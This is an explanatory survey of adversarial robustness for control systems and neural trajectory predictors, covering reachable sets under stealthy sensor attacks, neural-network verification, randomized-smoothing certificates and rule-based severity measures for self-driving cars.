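For some systems, engineers can put an upper bound on the effect of an attack by calculating the reachable set, which contains every state that an attacker within a given budget could force the system into. Checking whether a path arrives at its goal tests one attacked output, but the reachable set covers every attack within the budget. If the set contains no dangerous state, none of those attacks can cause one.

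### A robot near a wall

Suppose a robot follows a line on the floor, and x is its distance from the line in metres. At each step, its controller removes a fifth of that distance, and an attacker can push the robot up to 0.1 m to either side:

x(k+1) = 0.8 · x(k) + d(k), with |d(k)| ≤ 0.1

A wall stands 0.6 m from the line. The attacker moves the robot furthest by always pushing it towards the wall, which takes it 0.1 m from the line, then 0.18 m, 0.244 m and so on. The pushes and corrections balance when 0.2 · x = 0.1, at x = 0.5. The robot approaches 0.5 m but never passes it, so it always stays at least 0.1 m from the wall.

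If the controller removes only a tenth of the distance, 0.9 replaces 0.8 and the balance point moves to 1.0 m. Nine pushes in the same direction would take the robot to 0.61 m, far enough to hit the wall. But a tester who tried only alternating left and right pushes would never see this robot more than 0.1 m from the line, and might conclude that it couldn't reach the wall.

Most systems need several numbers to describe their state, such as position, speed and heading. For a linear system, the general form is

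x(k+1) = A · x(k) + B · d(k), with d(k)ᵀ W d(k) ≤ 1

A and B are matrices, and W sets the attacker's budget. For the robot, W is 100, because 100 · d² ≤ 1 means that |d| ≤ 0.1. Applying the formula repeatedly from a starting state x(1) gives

x(k) = A^(k−1) · x(1) + Σⱼ A^j · B · d(k−1−j), with j running from 0 to k − 2

The reachable set at step k contains every value of x(k) that a permitted sequence of disturbances can produce. Each later step multiplies the effect of a disturbance by A. If this makes old disturbances fade, as when A = 0.8, the set stays within a finite region however long the attack lasts.

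### Attacks that raise no alarm

Many control systems have a detector that predicts the next sensor readings and subtracts the prediction from the actual readings to get the residual, r. The detector raises an alarm if rᵀΠr exceeds 1, where the matrix Π sets the threshold. A stealthy attack keeps rᵀΠr at or below 1.

*Security Metrics of Networked Control Systems* (Murguia, Shames and colleagues, 2018) studies an attacker who adds false data to some of a linear system's sensor readings. It rewrites the system's equations to replace the false data with the residual, which is the difference between the readings received and those predicted. The alarm threshold acts as the perturbation budget, and the reachable set contains every state the attacker could force the system into without raising an alarm. A stricter threshold gives a smaller set, but the threshold must be loose enough to allow for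 ordinary noise.

Murguia and colleagues assume that this noise has a fixed maximum, so a well-designed detector gives no false alarms once it has settled. *A Comparison of Stealthy Sensor Attacks on Control Systems* (Hashemi, Murguia and Ruths, 2017) considers Gaussian noise, which has no maximum and therefore causes occasional false alarms. An operator might notice an attack that raised no alarms at all, because the false alarms would stop too. A "hidden" attack avoids this by raising alarms at the usual rate. However, nothing limits the size of the attack at the steps when an alarm sounds, so the reachable set is the entire state space. Hashemi and colleagues get a finite set only by leaving out the part of the attack above the threshold, where the attacker could do the most damage.

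The set of states an attacker can force without raising any alarms can be unbounded if the system is unstable on its own, like a pencil balanced on its tip. By falsifying every sensor, the attacker can cancel the corrections that keep the controller's estimate of the state accurate. The error in the estimate then grows as the unstable system would. If it grows by 10% per step and the attack adds another 0.1 each time, it reaches 1.6 after 10 steps and 116 after 50.

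This attacker knows the whole system and can read and change every sensor. Hashemi and colleagues compare planning for such an opponent to designing a building for a 1000-year earthquake. Stealth also limits the attacker. Escudero, Chong and colleagues (2023) note in *Safety monitoring under stealthy sensor injection attacks using reachable sets* that stealthy attacks often can't cause quick, severe damage but can do harm over a long time, for example by wearing out equipment.

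### Enclosing the set in an ellipsoid

It is usually impractical to calculate the exact reachable set, so Murguia and colleagues enclose it in an ellipsoid, which is a stretched ball. With a single disturbance, the method works like this:

1. Measure how far the state is from zero with V(x) = xᵀPx. The matrix P sets the shape of the ellipsoid, which contains all states with V(x) ≤ 1.
2. Choose a number a between 0 and 1. Look for a P such that, for every state and every disturbance, V at the next step is at most a · V(x) + (1 − a) · dᵀWd.
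3. Since dᵀWd is at most 1, a state inside the ellipsoid has a V of at most a + (1 − a) = 1 at the next step, so it can't leave.
4. Among all the matrices P that meet this condition, find the one with the smallest ellipsoid. The condition is equivalent to a linear matrix inequality, a type of constraint that standard optimisation software can handle.
5. Repeat this for other values of a and keep the smallest ellipsoid.

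With N separate disturbances, such as sensor noise and the attack, the limit on V rises from 1 to α = (N − a) ÷ (1 − a).

For the robot with the factor 0.8, P is a single number. The condition in step 2 becomes P ≤ 100 · (1 − a) · (a − 0.64) ÷ a, and the robot stays within 1 ÷ √P of the line. Here are the results for four values of a:

| a | Largest P | Robot stays within | Margin to the wall at 0.6 m |
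|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 2.57 | 0.62 m | −0.02 m |
| 0.8 | 4.00 | 0.50 m | 0.10 m |
| 0.9 | 2.89 | 0.59 m | 0.01 m |
| 0.95 | 1.63 | 0.78 m | −0.18 m |

All four bounds are correct because the robot stays within each distance. The 0.8 bound happens to give the exact set of reachable states, and the others give sets that are too large. Such an over-approximation contains every state the attacker can reach and perhaps some that the attacker can't. If the set misses the wall, the robot is safe, but if it touches the wall, as in the first and last rows, the robot may or may not be safe.

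Murguia and colleagues make this point themselves, but when their example produces overlaps, they conclude that undetected attacks can reach the critical states, meaning those that endanger the system. The overlaps don't prove this. A tester needs an actual sequence of disturbances that reaches a critical state, like the nine pushes against the weaker controller.

### Volume and distance to danger

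Murguia and colleagues propose two measures of the harm that stealthy attacks could do. One is the volume of the reachable set. The other is its smallest distance to the critical states, such as an overflowing tank or, in an example from Escudero and colleagues, two vehicles with no space between them. They estimate both from the ellipsoid. If the critical states lie beyond a flat boundary cᵀx = b, where c has length 1, then

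distance = |b| − √(α · cᵀP⁻¹c)

The square root is how far the ellipsoid extends towards the boundary, and a negative result means that they overlap. (The paper's formula divides by α instead of multiplying. This is probably a misprint, since a larger α means a larger ellipsoid.)

Their example has three state variables and three sensors, and a state is critical if the first variable is −15 or lower.

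| Sensors attacked | Volume | Distance to critical states |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 151 | 8.07 |
| 2 | 454 | 4.20 |
| 3 | 219 | 8.60 |
| 1 and 2 | 953 | −2.38 |
| 1 and 3 | 280 | 6.85 |
| 2 and 3 | 2,063 | −6.67 |
| All three | 4,300 | −23.01 |

Attacking sensor 3 gives a reachable set with 46% more volume than attacking sensor 1, but the larger set is farther from the critical states. This is possible because volume depends on how far the set extends in every direction, while the distance depends only on how far it extends towards the critical states. If an attacker can move the state only along a line, the reachable set has zero volume, even if the line leads straight into the critical states. The units of volume are also the product of the units of all the variables, so volumes can't be meaningfully compared between systems with different variables.

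The choice of measure can affect what an engineer decides to protect. Murguia and colleagues redesigned the controller and detector to make the set as small as possible for each combination of attacked sensors. They then asked which sensor to secure if there were only enough money for one:

| Sensor secured | Sensors left to the attacker | Volume | Distance to critical states |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 and 3 | 236 | 9.74 |
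| 2 | 1 and 3 | 137 | 9.23 |
| 3 | 1 and 2 | 456 | 5.15 |

Sensor 2 is the best sensor to secure by volume, and sensor 1 by distance. The disagreement matters little here because the ellipsoid contains no critical states whichever sensor is secure. The redesign mattered more, raising the distance for an attack on sensors 2 and 3 from −6.67 to 9.74 and turning an inconclusive result into a proof of safety. With all three sensors under attack, the distance rose only to −1.88, so safety remains unproven in that case.

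Besides making the set small, Murguia and colleagues required the redesigned system to perform well when nobody was attacking it. They needed this second requirement because a controller that ignored its sensors would be immune to false readings but unable to respond to real ones.

### When the controller is a neural network

The ellipsoid method needs a linear system, and neural networks aren't linear. Many consist of units that return zero for a negative input and return a positive input unchanged. If a unit's input could have either sign, an exact calculation has to consider both cases. According to *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks* (2026), the complexity of the exact set grows with the number of such units, which depends on the range of starting states, the size of the network and the number of time steps.

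Most tools therefore use an over-approximation here too. The program in *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) starts with a box of possible states and calculates linear upper and lower bounds on the controller's output and the system's motion for that box. It then draws a new box around every state the system could reach one step later, and repeats the process. If the boxes become too large to prove that the system meets its safety requirement, the program can split them and examine each part separately.

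They tested the program on 12 standard problems, seven of which are shown here:

| System | State variables | Hidden units in the network | Time steps | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 6 | 100 | 50 | Proved in 0.5 s |
| Attitude control | 6 | 192 | 30 | Proved in 3.5 s |
| Car driving to a target | 4 | 500 | 50 | Proved in 79 s |
| Robot avoiding an obstacle | 4 | 128 | 30 | Proved in 865 s |
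| Airplane | 12 | 220 | 20 | Set calculated in 15 s, but the requirement doesn't hold |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 192 | 50 | Not solved |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 512 | 40 | Not solved |

The program solved ten of the 12 problems. It proved that six requirements hold and calculated reachable sets for four that don't. Akinwande and colleagues identified those four by simulating sampled starting states, since an over-approximation can't prove that a requirement fails. Neither the program nor the five other tools they tried solved the quadrotor or docking problems.

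The size of the network is a poor guide to difficulty. The quadrotor's network has fewer than half as many hidden units as the car's, but the quadrotor's starting states cover a much wider range. The car's network was also easier than expected for one with 500 units, because the program's first pass left only seven of them undecided.

These results provide little evidence about an attacker who interferes at every step, because nearly all the uncertainty is in the starting state. Only the car problem includes a continuing disturbance, and it is tiny.

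### How quickly do the bounds loosen?

Akinwande and colleagues describe two reasons the bounds loosen but don't report how fast this happens. Simple examples show how quickly each one can loosen the bounds.

One cause of overly wide ranges is that the calculation can ignore how the controller's response depends on the state. Suppose x is between −1 and 1, and the controller subtracts half of x at each step. The next x must be between −0.5 and 0.5. But a program that bounds x and the subtracted amount separately has to allow for subtracting −0.5 from x = 1, so it returns a range from −1.5 to 1.5. After ten steps, it would put x within 58 of zero, when x is really within 0.001 of zero.

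The other cause, called wrapping, is drawing boxes around sets that turn. If a square set turns by 45° at each step, the upright box needed to enclose it is 1.41 times as wide as the square. If each new box has to enclose the previous box after it turns, the box is 32 times as wide after ten steps, although the true set hasn't grown. With turns of 5°, the box is about 55 times as wide after 50 steps.

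Akinwande and colleagues reduce the first problem by carrying linear bounds across several steps instead of drawing a new box at each one. Their method can split the set at later steps as well as at the start, which made the final sets 1.4 to 1.7 times smaller in two tests with a fixed number of splits. Another program, CORA, uses shapes that can turn with the set. It solved the car problem in 13 seconds, compared with 79 for their method, and gave a tighter result, but it couldn't handle the 12-variable airplane.

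### Networks that use camera images

A harder test in the same study was a car that uses a camera to brake for a stopped obstacle. A learned image generator replaced the camera, and its images could vary slightly at every step. An earlier study had divided the possible distances and speeds into 10,000 cells. It left 3,868 of them undecided because simulations found no collisions but the researchers couldn't prove that none could happen. Akinwande and colleagues settled 1,116 of these, leaving 2,752.

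However, analysing the network was necessary for only 11 of the 1,116 cells. In the other 1,105, the car would stop in time even if the network never applied the brakes.

Even a complete proof would apply to the image generator, not the real camera. *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (2025) explains that the calculation needs a mapping from states to images that works on whole sets of states, and a real camera doesn't provide one. The proof applies to the real system only to the extent that the controller responds to generated images as it would to real ones.

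Rober, Rose and How (2026), in *GUARDIAN*, avoid the need for an image generator by doing part of the calculation while the system is running. They simulated an aircraft taxiing along a runway, with a neural network that estimated its position from images of 8 × 16 pixels. An attacker who changed each pixel value by at most 0.021 could steer it off the runway. Their defence has three steps:

1. Find all the estimates that the network could have returned for images within the attacker's budget of the one it received. Add the network's ordinary error to get a box that must contain the aircraft's true state.
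2. Look up which states are still safe, meaning that some way of steering would keep the aircraft on the runway whatever the other disturbances, such as wind. The researchers calculate this in advance by treating the problem as a game between the steering and the worst disturbances.
3. If the planned steering could lead from any state in the box to an unsafe one, replace it with the safest available steering.

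With this defence, the aircraft stayed on the runway under the same attack. The calculation took about 0.03 seconds per step, fast enough for steps of 0.1 seconds.

The aircraft has only three state variables, and the method would be hard to extend to many more. The time to bound the network grows fairly slowly with its size, but the game in step 2 usually requires a grid of all possible states. With 100 values per variable, the grid has a million states for three variables and 10²⁴ for twelve. The proof of safety also requires the box to be small enough that the same steering direction is safe for every state near the edge of the safe region. The box's size depends on the image, so the program can check this condition only while the aircraft is moving.

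## What can be guaranteed about the output under every small perturbation?

A certificate is a proved limit on how far a model's output can move under every perturbation within a budget. Reachable-set programs find these limits by analysing the network's internals, which is slow or imprecise for large networks. Randomized smoothing avoids this analysis by changing the model so that it runs the original model on many copies of the input, each with different random noise, and combines the outputs. A small attack may completely change the original model's output for one input, but it barely changes which noisy copies are likely to occur, so it can't change the combined output much.

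### How noise produces a guarantee

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved the basic result for classifiers in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019). Their smoothed classifier adds normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ to every number in the input and returns the label that the original model gives most often.

Suppose the original model answers "panda" for a share p of the noisy copies. An attacker then changes the input by δ, whose length ‖δ‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The share of "panda" answers is still at least

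Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖ ÷ σ)

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. The formula describes the worst possible model, one whose answers switch at a straight boundary at right angles to the attack, so that the attack pushes as many copies as possible across it. "Panda" keeps its majority as long as the expression is above one half, which means that ‖δ‖ must be less than

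R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

R is the certified radius. If σ is 0.3 and 90% of the copies give the same answer, R is 0.3 × 1.28 = 0.38.

The proof holds for any original model, and no larger radius can be proved from p alone. Nobody can calculate p exactly for a neural network, so testers estimate it from a sample and use a cautious lower limit. The certificate therefore holds only with a stated confidence, such as 99.9%.

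### Mean and median smoothing

Mean smoothing averages each forecast coordinate over noisy copies of the input, because a forecast is a list of coordinates with no majority answer to count. *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression* (2026) explains that this averaging reduces the differences between predictions for nearby inputs, which can otherwise be large.

The guarantee for the mean requires a lowest possible output l and a highest possible output u. If the clean mean is m and the attacker's budget is r, the attacked mean lies between

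l + (u − l) · Φ(z − r ÷ σ) and l + (u − l) · Φ(z + r ÷ σ), where z = Φ⁻¹((m − l) ÷ (u − l))

Chiang, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Detection as Regression*, point out that these limits can be very loose, and proposed using the median instead. The attacked median lies between two percentiles of the clean outputs:

the Φ(−r ÷ σ) quantile and the Φ(r ÷ σ) quantile

This follows from the classifier result if we replace "the answer is panda" with "the coordinate is below 3 m". For a budget of σ/2, the attacked median must lie between the 31st and 69th percentiles of the clean outputs. If 69% of the clean outputs are below 3 m, at least half of the attacked outputs must be too, so their median can't exceed 3 m.

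Suppose a forecast's sideways coordinate can range from −10 m to 10 m, but over the noisy copies it is normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 0.2 m. For the same perturbation budget, the mean is guaranteed to stay within ±3.8 m and the median within ±0.1 m. The mean's limits are wider because they have to allow for a few copies at the extremes, which would hardly affect the median.

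Bahari, Saadatnejad and colleagues (2024), in *Certified Human Trajectory Prediction*, applied both methods to forecasts of pedestrians' movements. A pedestrian's coordinates have no natural maximum, so for the mean they took the range of the model's forecasts on its training data and cut off anything outside it. The median still gave considerably smaller limits. These are its results for a budget of 0.1 m over a pedestrian's whole past track:

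| Model | Final error, original model | Final error, smoothed model | Limit on the smoothed model's final error under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| D-Pool | 1.14 m | 1.23 m | 2.00 m |
| AutoBot | 1.14 m | 1.17 m | 2.05 m |
| EqMotion | 1.12 m | 1.14 m | 2.07 m |

Smoothing reduced accuracy only slightly. Bahari and colleagues conclude from the last column that the most accurate model isn't necessarily the most robust, but the models' limits differ by only 7 cm. As with reachable sets, the real worst case may be smaller than these limits. Their "certified collision rate" may therefore overstate the collisions an attack could cause, because it counts every scene in which a neighbour comes within the certified limits, whether or not an attack could move the forecast there. For EqMotion this rate is 57%, compared with an ordinary collision rate of 10.6%.

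Their limits are also less certain than they look, because they took the percentiles directly from a sample of 100 noisy copies. At their lowest noise level, 0.08 m, the upper limit is roughly the 89th of the 100 sorted values. They would have needed the 95th to be 95% sure of covering the true percentile. Chiang and colleagues make this kind of correction.

More noise tightens the certificate, because both percentiles move towards the median. Bahari and colleagues note that with infinite noise, the smoothed model would return the same forecast for every input. The certificate would then be perfect even though the model is useless, so a certificate means little without the model's error on unperturbed inputs.

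### When the noisy copies disagree

Combining outputs can fail badly when there are several good answers. Suppose that in the grid example 60% of the noisy copies pass above the obstacle at (3,0), through (3,1), and 40% pass below it, through (3,−1). The average path goes through (3,0.2) and hits the obstacle. The median path goes through (3,1), but its certificate for a budget of half of σ runs from −1 to 1 at that step, a range that includes the obstacle.

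Kumar and Goldstein (2021), in *Center Smoothing*, treat each output as a whole instead of combining outputs coordinate by coordinate. Their method works with any distance that obeys the triangle inequality, which includes the average displacement error (ADE) and the discrete Fréchet distance but not dynamic time warping. The smoothed output is the centre of the smallest ball that contains at least half of the noisy outputs, where a ball is the set of all outputs within a given distance of its centre.

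To get a guarantee, find a radius R such that more than half of the noisy outputs stay within R of the clean centre c, whatever the attacker does within the budget. After an attack, the smallest ball containing half of the outputs has a new centre c′ and a radius of at most R. One ball contains more than half of the outputs and the other at least half, so they must share some output y. Therefore

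d(c, c′) ≤ d(c, y) + d(y, c′) ≤ 2R

Finding the exact centre can be very hard, so in practice the program picks the sampled output with the smallest median distance to the others, which raises the limit to 3R. On the grid, it would pick the upper detour, a path the planner returned.

With a budget equal to σ and the settings that Kumar and Goldstein used, the ball around the clean centre must contain about 87% of the outputs for noisy copies of the clean input, plus a small allowance for sampling error. If that takes a radius of 0.5 m, the attacked path is guaranteed, at the chosen confidence level, to stay within 1.5 m of the clean one. The program returns no answer if a fresh sample doesn't confirm its choice of centre. Their experiments were on images, not paths. In one, for a typical picture, the box that a model drew around a face kept at least 80% overlap with the clean box under every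 attack within the budget.

A single output path cannot show that the model predicted two possible paths. Figueiredo, Mathiesen and colleagues (2026), in *Clustered Randomized Smoothing for Stochastic Prediction Functions*, sort the noisy outputs into clusters and average within each one. The smoothed model then picks a cluster at random, in proportion to its size. The certificate is a lower limit on the probability that the output falls within a set of boxes, one per cluster.

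In a test on a simulated drone that could fly through either of two gaps between obstacles, the original controller crashed in 36 of 100 flights. A version of mean smoothing that discards the most extreme outputs crashed in 41, because the average of the two routes led into the obstacles. Clustered smoothing crashed in 10.

In another experiment, a simulated car had to decide whether to go when an oncoming driver might turn across its path. It went if its model gave at least a 95% probability that the other driver would wait. Both cars went in 16.5% of 200 scenes with the trimmed average, 7.5% with the ordinary mean and 2.5% with clustering. Some of that improvement comes from caution, since a car whose model never reached 95% would never go and would score zero.

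### Certificates with and without the true future

All the guarantees so far limit how far the smoothed output can move from its clean output, so a car could calculate them while driving. Other guarantees limit the output's distance from the true future, so testers can calculate them only on recordings.

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *TrajPAC*, formally defined each idea. Let s be the largest acceptable distance. A model has label robustness if every forecast it could return for any perturbed input within the budget is within s of the recorded future. It has pure robustness if every such forecast is within s of at least one forecast that the model could return for the clean input. The words "at least one" are needed because these models can randomly return different forecasts for the same input.

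| Certificate | What it limits | Needs the true future? |
|---|---|---|
| Mean or median smoothing | Movement of each coordinate | No |
| Center smoothing | Distance from the clean output | No |
| Clustered smoothing | Probability of leaving the boxes | No |
| Pure robustness | Distance to the nearest clean forecast | No |
| Bahari and colleagues' limit on final error | Distance from the recorded future | Yes |
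| Label robustness | Distance from the recorded future | Yes |

By the triangle inequality, the error under attack is at most the clean error plus the limit on how far the prediction can move. For EqMotion, the limit on the final position's movement averaged 0.99 m, and the clean error was 1.14 m. The sum is 2.13 m, close to the 2.07 m that Bahari and colleagues calculated directly.

A model can be stable without being accurate. *TrajPAC* tested four models on 15 pedestrian tracks, allowing each coordinate to change by up to 0.03 m. For AgentFormer, it found violations of label robustness on 13 tracks with s set to 1 m, but violations of pure robustness on only three, even with a stricter limit of 0.5 m. So on most tracks, the problem was that some of AgentFormer's forecasts were poor, not that the attack moved them far.

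The method leaves the model unchanged, unlike smoothing. It samples thousands of perturbed inputs, fits a simple linear formula to the resulting errors, and adds a margin that covers every sampled error. If the highest value of the formula plus the margin is below s, the model passes. The method guarantees, with 99% confidence, that at most 1% of random perturbations produce errors outside the margin. This is weaker than a certificate against an attacker, who would search for perturbations in that 1%. However, a standard attack failed on every case that had passed.

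A certificate computed without the true future also can't show that the correct output has changed, as it had in the example where the planner didn't account for the new obstacle.

### TrajRS and the ceiling on its radii

Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *TrajRS*, combined smoothing with the recorded future. They define two kinds of robustness:

- For the **optimal prediction**, the best of k forecasts must stay within s of the recorded future.
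- For **all possible predictions**, every forecast must stay within s of it.

In both cases, a program adds noise to the past tracks and counts how many noisy copies are safe by the chosen definition. If p is a conservative lower bound on the share of safe copies, the certified radius is R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p), the same as for a classifier, with "safe" replacing the predicted class.

The test of all possible predictions can't check every forecast, so it draws 1,000 forecasts for each noisy copy and requires strong evidence that at least 99% are safe. In practice, a copy passes if at most one of its 1,000 forecasts is unsafe. These are the certified radii for one pedestrian in the ETH/UCY recordings, with σ = 0.3 m and 1,000 noisy copies:

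| Smoothed model | s = 2 m | s = 3 m | s = 4 m | s = 5 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectron++ | 0.73 m | 0.73 m | 0.73 m | 0.73 m |
| MID | 0.73 m | 0.73 m | 0.73 m | 0.73 m |
| AgentFormer | None | 0.25 m | 0.48 m | 0.70 m |
| MemoNet | None | 0.17 m | 0.38 m | 0.56 m |

Trajectron++ and MID seem to be equally robust, and a looser safety limit seems not to help them. But 0.73 m is simply the largest radius that 1,000 copies can certify. If the true share of safe copies is p, the chance that all 1,000 are safe is p¹⁰⁰⁰. The cautious lower limit is the p that makes this chance equal to the permitted error rate, α:

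p = α^(1/1000)

*TrajRS* gives α as 0.001, which makes p 0.9931 and the largest radius 2.46σ, or 0.74 m. The published 0.73 m fits 2.43σ, which results from halving α, as two-sided confidence intervals do. Either way, the repeated 0.73 m shows only that every noisy copy passed, so one of these models could be much more robust than the other.

The same ceiling appears in results on the Stanford Drone Dataset, which records positions in pixels. With σ = 3, MID's certified radius for one pedestrian was 4.39 with a safety limit of 40 pixels, 6.60 with 50, and 7.29, again 2.43σ, with both 60 and 70. Taking ten times as many samples would raise the ceiling only to about 3.2σ.

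For the optimal prediction, the researchers tested 500 tracks from each dataset with 10,000 noisy copies. In the plotted comparisons, the smoothed models had a higher certified safety rate than the original models achieved under a real attack, until the radius reached the ceiling. Smoothing with σ = 1 m raised MemoNet's best-of-20 error on clean ETH/UCY tracks from 0.21 m to 0.59 m, but slightly reduced the errors of Trajectron++ and MID.

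With noise of σ = 0.1 m, AgentFormer's error halved, from 0.28 m to 0.14 m. The improvement probably comes from drawing on many more forecasts rather than from the noise itself. The original model makes 20 forecasts, while the smoothed one makes 20 for each of 10,000 noisy copies of the input and then picks 20 representatives of the whole collection, which should cover the possibilities better.

The theorem guarantees that most noisy copies of the attacked input stay safe. It does not cover the single representative path that the smoothed model returns, which the program checks only for the clean input. Center smoothing would help. If more than half of the outputs are within s of the true future, then by the same argument about overlapping balls, their exact centre is within 2s of it.

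### Smoothing against real attacks

*Evaluating randomized smoothing as a defense against adversarial attacks in trajectory prediction* tested smoothing without calculating certificates. It averaged the forecasts from 20 noisy copies and measured the ADE. Here are some of the results for Trajectron++ on recordings of German roundabouts:

| Smoothing | Error with no attack | Error under attack, budget 0.25 m |
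|---|---|---|
| None | 0.12 m | 4.99 m |
| Noise on positions, σ = 0.25 m | 0.34 m | 1.41 m |
| Noise on acceleration and steering, σ = 1 m | 0.79 m | 10.60 m |
| Noise on acceleration and steering, in training too, σ = 0.25 m | 0.38 m | 0.49 m |

Depending on its settings, smoothing either removed most of the damage from attacks or doubled it, and the best settings varied between models. On left turns in a driving simulator, the best smoothing reduced Trajectron++'s error under attack only from 0.66 m to 0.64 m.

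In most of the study's tests, smoothing reduced accuracy on clean inputs only marginally, if at all, which is the study's general conclusion. On the roundabouts, however, even the weakest smoothing of Trajectron++ more than doubled the error on clean inputs. Without a certificate, an attack designed specifically against the averaged forecast might also do more damage than the attacks tested.

### What the budget leaves out

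A certificate applies to a car only if the car uses the smoothed forecasts, which requires running the model on many noisy copies of the input. For EqMotion, 100 copies took less than 0.1 seconds on a graphics card. MID is far slower. On the computer used for *TrajPAC*, 10,000 samples took about 20 hours, so 1,000 copies would take about two hours.

The certified radius also allows less movement than its size suggests, because it limits the combined change to all the positions in the input. With a radius of 0.73 m and a track of eight positions, each position can move only 0.26 m if all eight shift equally. A track that drifts steadily sideways and ends 0.5 m from its original line has a total change of 0.85 m, which is outside the certificate, even though a car could easily drive it. The certificate does cover many zigzags that nobody could walk or drive, and guarding against them may make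 the radius smaller than it needs to be for realistic attacks.

When there are several pedestrians, the theorem in *TrajRS* limits the combined change across all their tracks to the radius R, although the paper's definitions allow each track to change by R. Under the theorem, an attack that changes four tracks equally can change each by at most R/2.

Certificates for a single output don't automatically extend to a whole rollout. Figueiredo and colleagues state that their certificate applies to the drone's controller at each time step. Their crash count is evidence about whole flights, but they have no proof that the drone will avoid the obstacles.

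The guarantee also depends on the choice of the error threshold s. The main *TrajRS* tests on ETH/UCY set s to an average error of 2 m, about seven to ten times the original models' best-of-20 error on clean inputs. A forecast that is wrong by 2 m can still count as safe even if it places a pedestrian on the pavement when she is about to step into the road.

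## How can severity be judged when no correct path is known?

Severity is how bad an attack's consequences are. A limit on distance can't measure it, because a 2 m error can be harmless or fatal. When nobody knows the right path, evaluators can judge severity by written rules, driving scores, human ratings, or the classes that safety and security engineers use. Each of these methods involves someone deciding what matters.

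### Size, chance and harm

Suppose one attack shifts a car's planned path 0.5 m towards a pedestrian at the kerb, and another shifts it 3 m into an empty lane. The second attack moves the path six times as far, but most people would rather face it than the first. A third attack, which steers the car into a plastic cone, shows that the chance of harm and the degree of harm are separate too. The chances in this table are invented:

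| Attack | Shift | Chance of a collision | Harm if it happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Towards a pedestrian | 0.5 m | 5% | Death or serious injury |
| Into an empty lane | 3 m | 0.1% | Injuries, if another car appears |
| Into a plastic cone | 1 m | 90% | A scratched bumper |

A different attack ranks first in each of the three columns. Multiplying chance by harm would give a single figure, the expected harm, but someone would first have to decide how much a scratched bumper counts relative to a death.

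Real results also show that a larger error doesn't always mean a higher chance of collision. *Senna-2* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared driving models on the same recordings, without attacking them. GenAD had a larger final error than VAD (0.81 m against 0.72 m), but its planned paths led to fewer collisions (0.52% against 0.62%). The collision rate doesn't include the car's speed, so it measures only the chance of a collision, not its severity.

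Schmidt and colleagues proposed a partial remedy for forecasts, a "lane miss rate" that takes account of lanes. It matches the predicted and real end points to lanes, and counts a miss if they are in unconnected lanes or too far apart along the road. This detects a forecast that wrongly puts a car among oncoming traffic. But it would rank the first two attacks in the table in the wrong order, because it counts the shift into the empty lane as a miss but not the shift towards the pedestrian, which stays within the lane.

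### Turning a rule into a margin

When no correct path is known, a trajectory can be judged against a rule such as "stay at least 2 m from pedestrians". Signal temporal logic is a language for writing such rules precisely, including when they apply. It also provides a number that measures by how much a trajectory keeps or breaks a rule. Researchers call this number "robustness", but "margin" is less confusing in a discussion of attacks. According to *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* (2026), the language dates from 2004 and the margin from 2010.

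*Exact Smooth Reformulations for Trajectory Optimization Under Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2025) gives the standard way to calculate it:

- The margin of a simple condition is the distance from its limit. For the pedestrian rule, this is the car's distance from the pedestrian minus 2 m.
- "Always" takes the smallest margin over the period, and "eventually" takes the largest.
- "And" takes the smaller of two margins, and "or" takes the larger.
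- "Not" reverses the sign.

Suppose the car's distance from the pedestrian at five successive moments is 6.7, 3.9, 2.3, 3.9 and 6.7 m. Subtracting the required 2 m gives 4.7, 1.9, 0.3, 1.9 and 4.7 m. The rule must hold at every moment, so the margin is the smallest of these, 0.3 m. If an attack shifts the path 0.5 m towards the pedestrian, the closest distance falls to 1.8 m and the margin to −0.2 m. A negative margin means the car has broken the rule.

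Now add a second rule, that the car must stay in its lane. A car 1.8 m wide in the middle of a 3.6 m lane has 0.9 m to spare on each side. These are the margins in metres:

| Path | Pedestrian rule | Lane rule | Both rules, joined by "and" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean output | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| 0.5 m towards the pedestrian | −0.2 | 0.4 | −0.2 |
| 3 m into the empty lane | 3.3 | −2.1 | −2.1 |

The pedestrian rule alone correctly identifies the dangerous attack. The combined margin makes the move into the empty lane look ten times worse because it treats a metre over the lane line like a metre too close to a person. Adding a speed limit would worsen this problem, since the formula would then compare metres with kilometres per hour.

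The margin also depends only on the worst moment. A car that comes within 1.8 m of someone for an instant gets the same margin as one that stays that close for a minute. Researchers have proposed many alternatives, and *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* (2026) compares several. One family measures time instead of space, such as how late a robot could be and still keep the rule.

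### Putting the rules in order

A rulebook is a set of rules with an order of priority. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (2019) introduced the idea for self-driving cars, on the assumption that a car may have to break one rule to follow a more important one, such as crossing a lane line to avoid hitting a child.

*Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks* (2026) defines how the order of the rules determines the order of the trajectories. Write r(x) for how badly trajectory x breaks rule r. Then x is at least as good as y if

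for every rule r with r(x) > r(y), there is a higher-priority rule r′ with r′(x) < r′(y)

A path x that breaks a rule more than path y can still be better, but only if it breaks a more important rule less. Suppose the pedestrian rule outranks the lane rule. The path into the empty lane breaks the lane rule by 2.1 m but keeps the pedestrian rule, which the other attacked path breaks by 0.2 m. So the path into the empty lane is better, and the attack towards the pedestrian is more severe.

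A rulebook can also rank two rules equally or leave their order undecided. *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (2026) points out that this makes rulebooks more general than the two usual methods. A weighted sum gives all rules the same rank, while a strict list has to rank every rule above or below every other. A rulebook may therefore leave two attacks unranked, which is inconvenient but shows where somebody still has to make a judgement.

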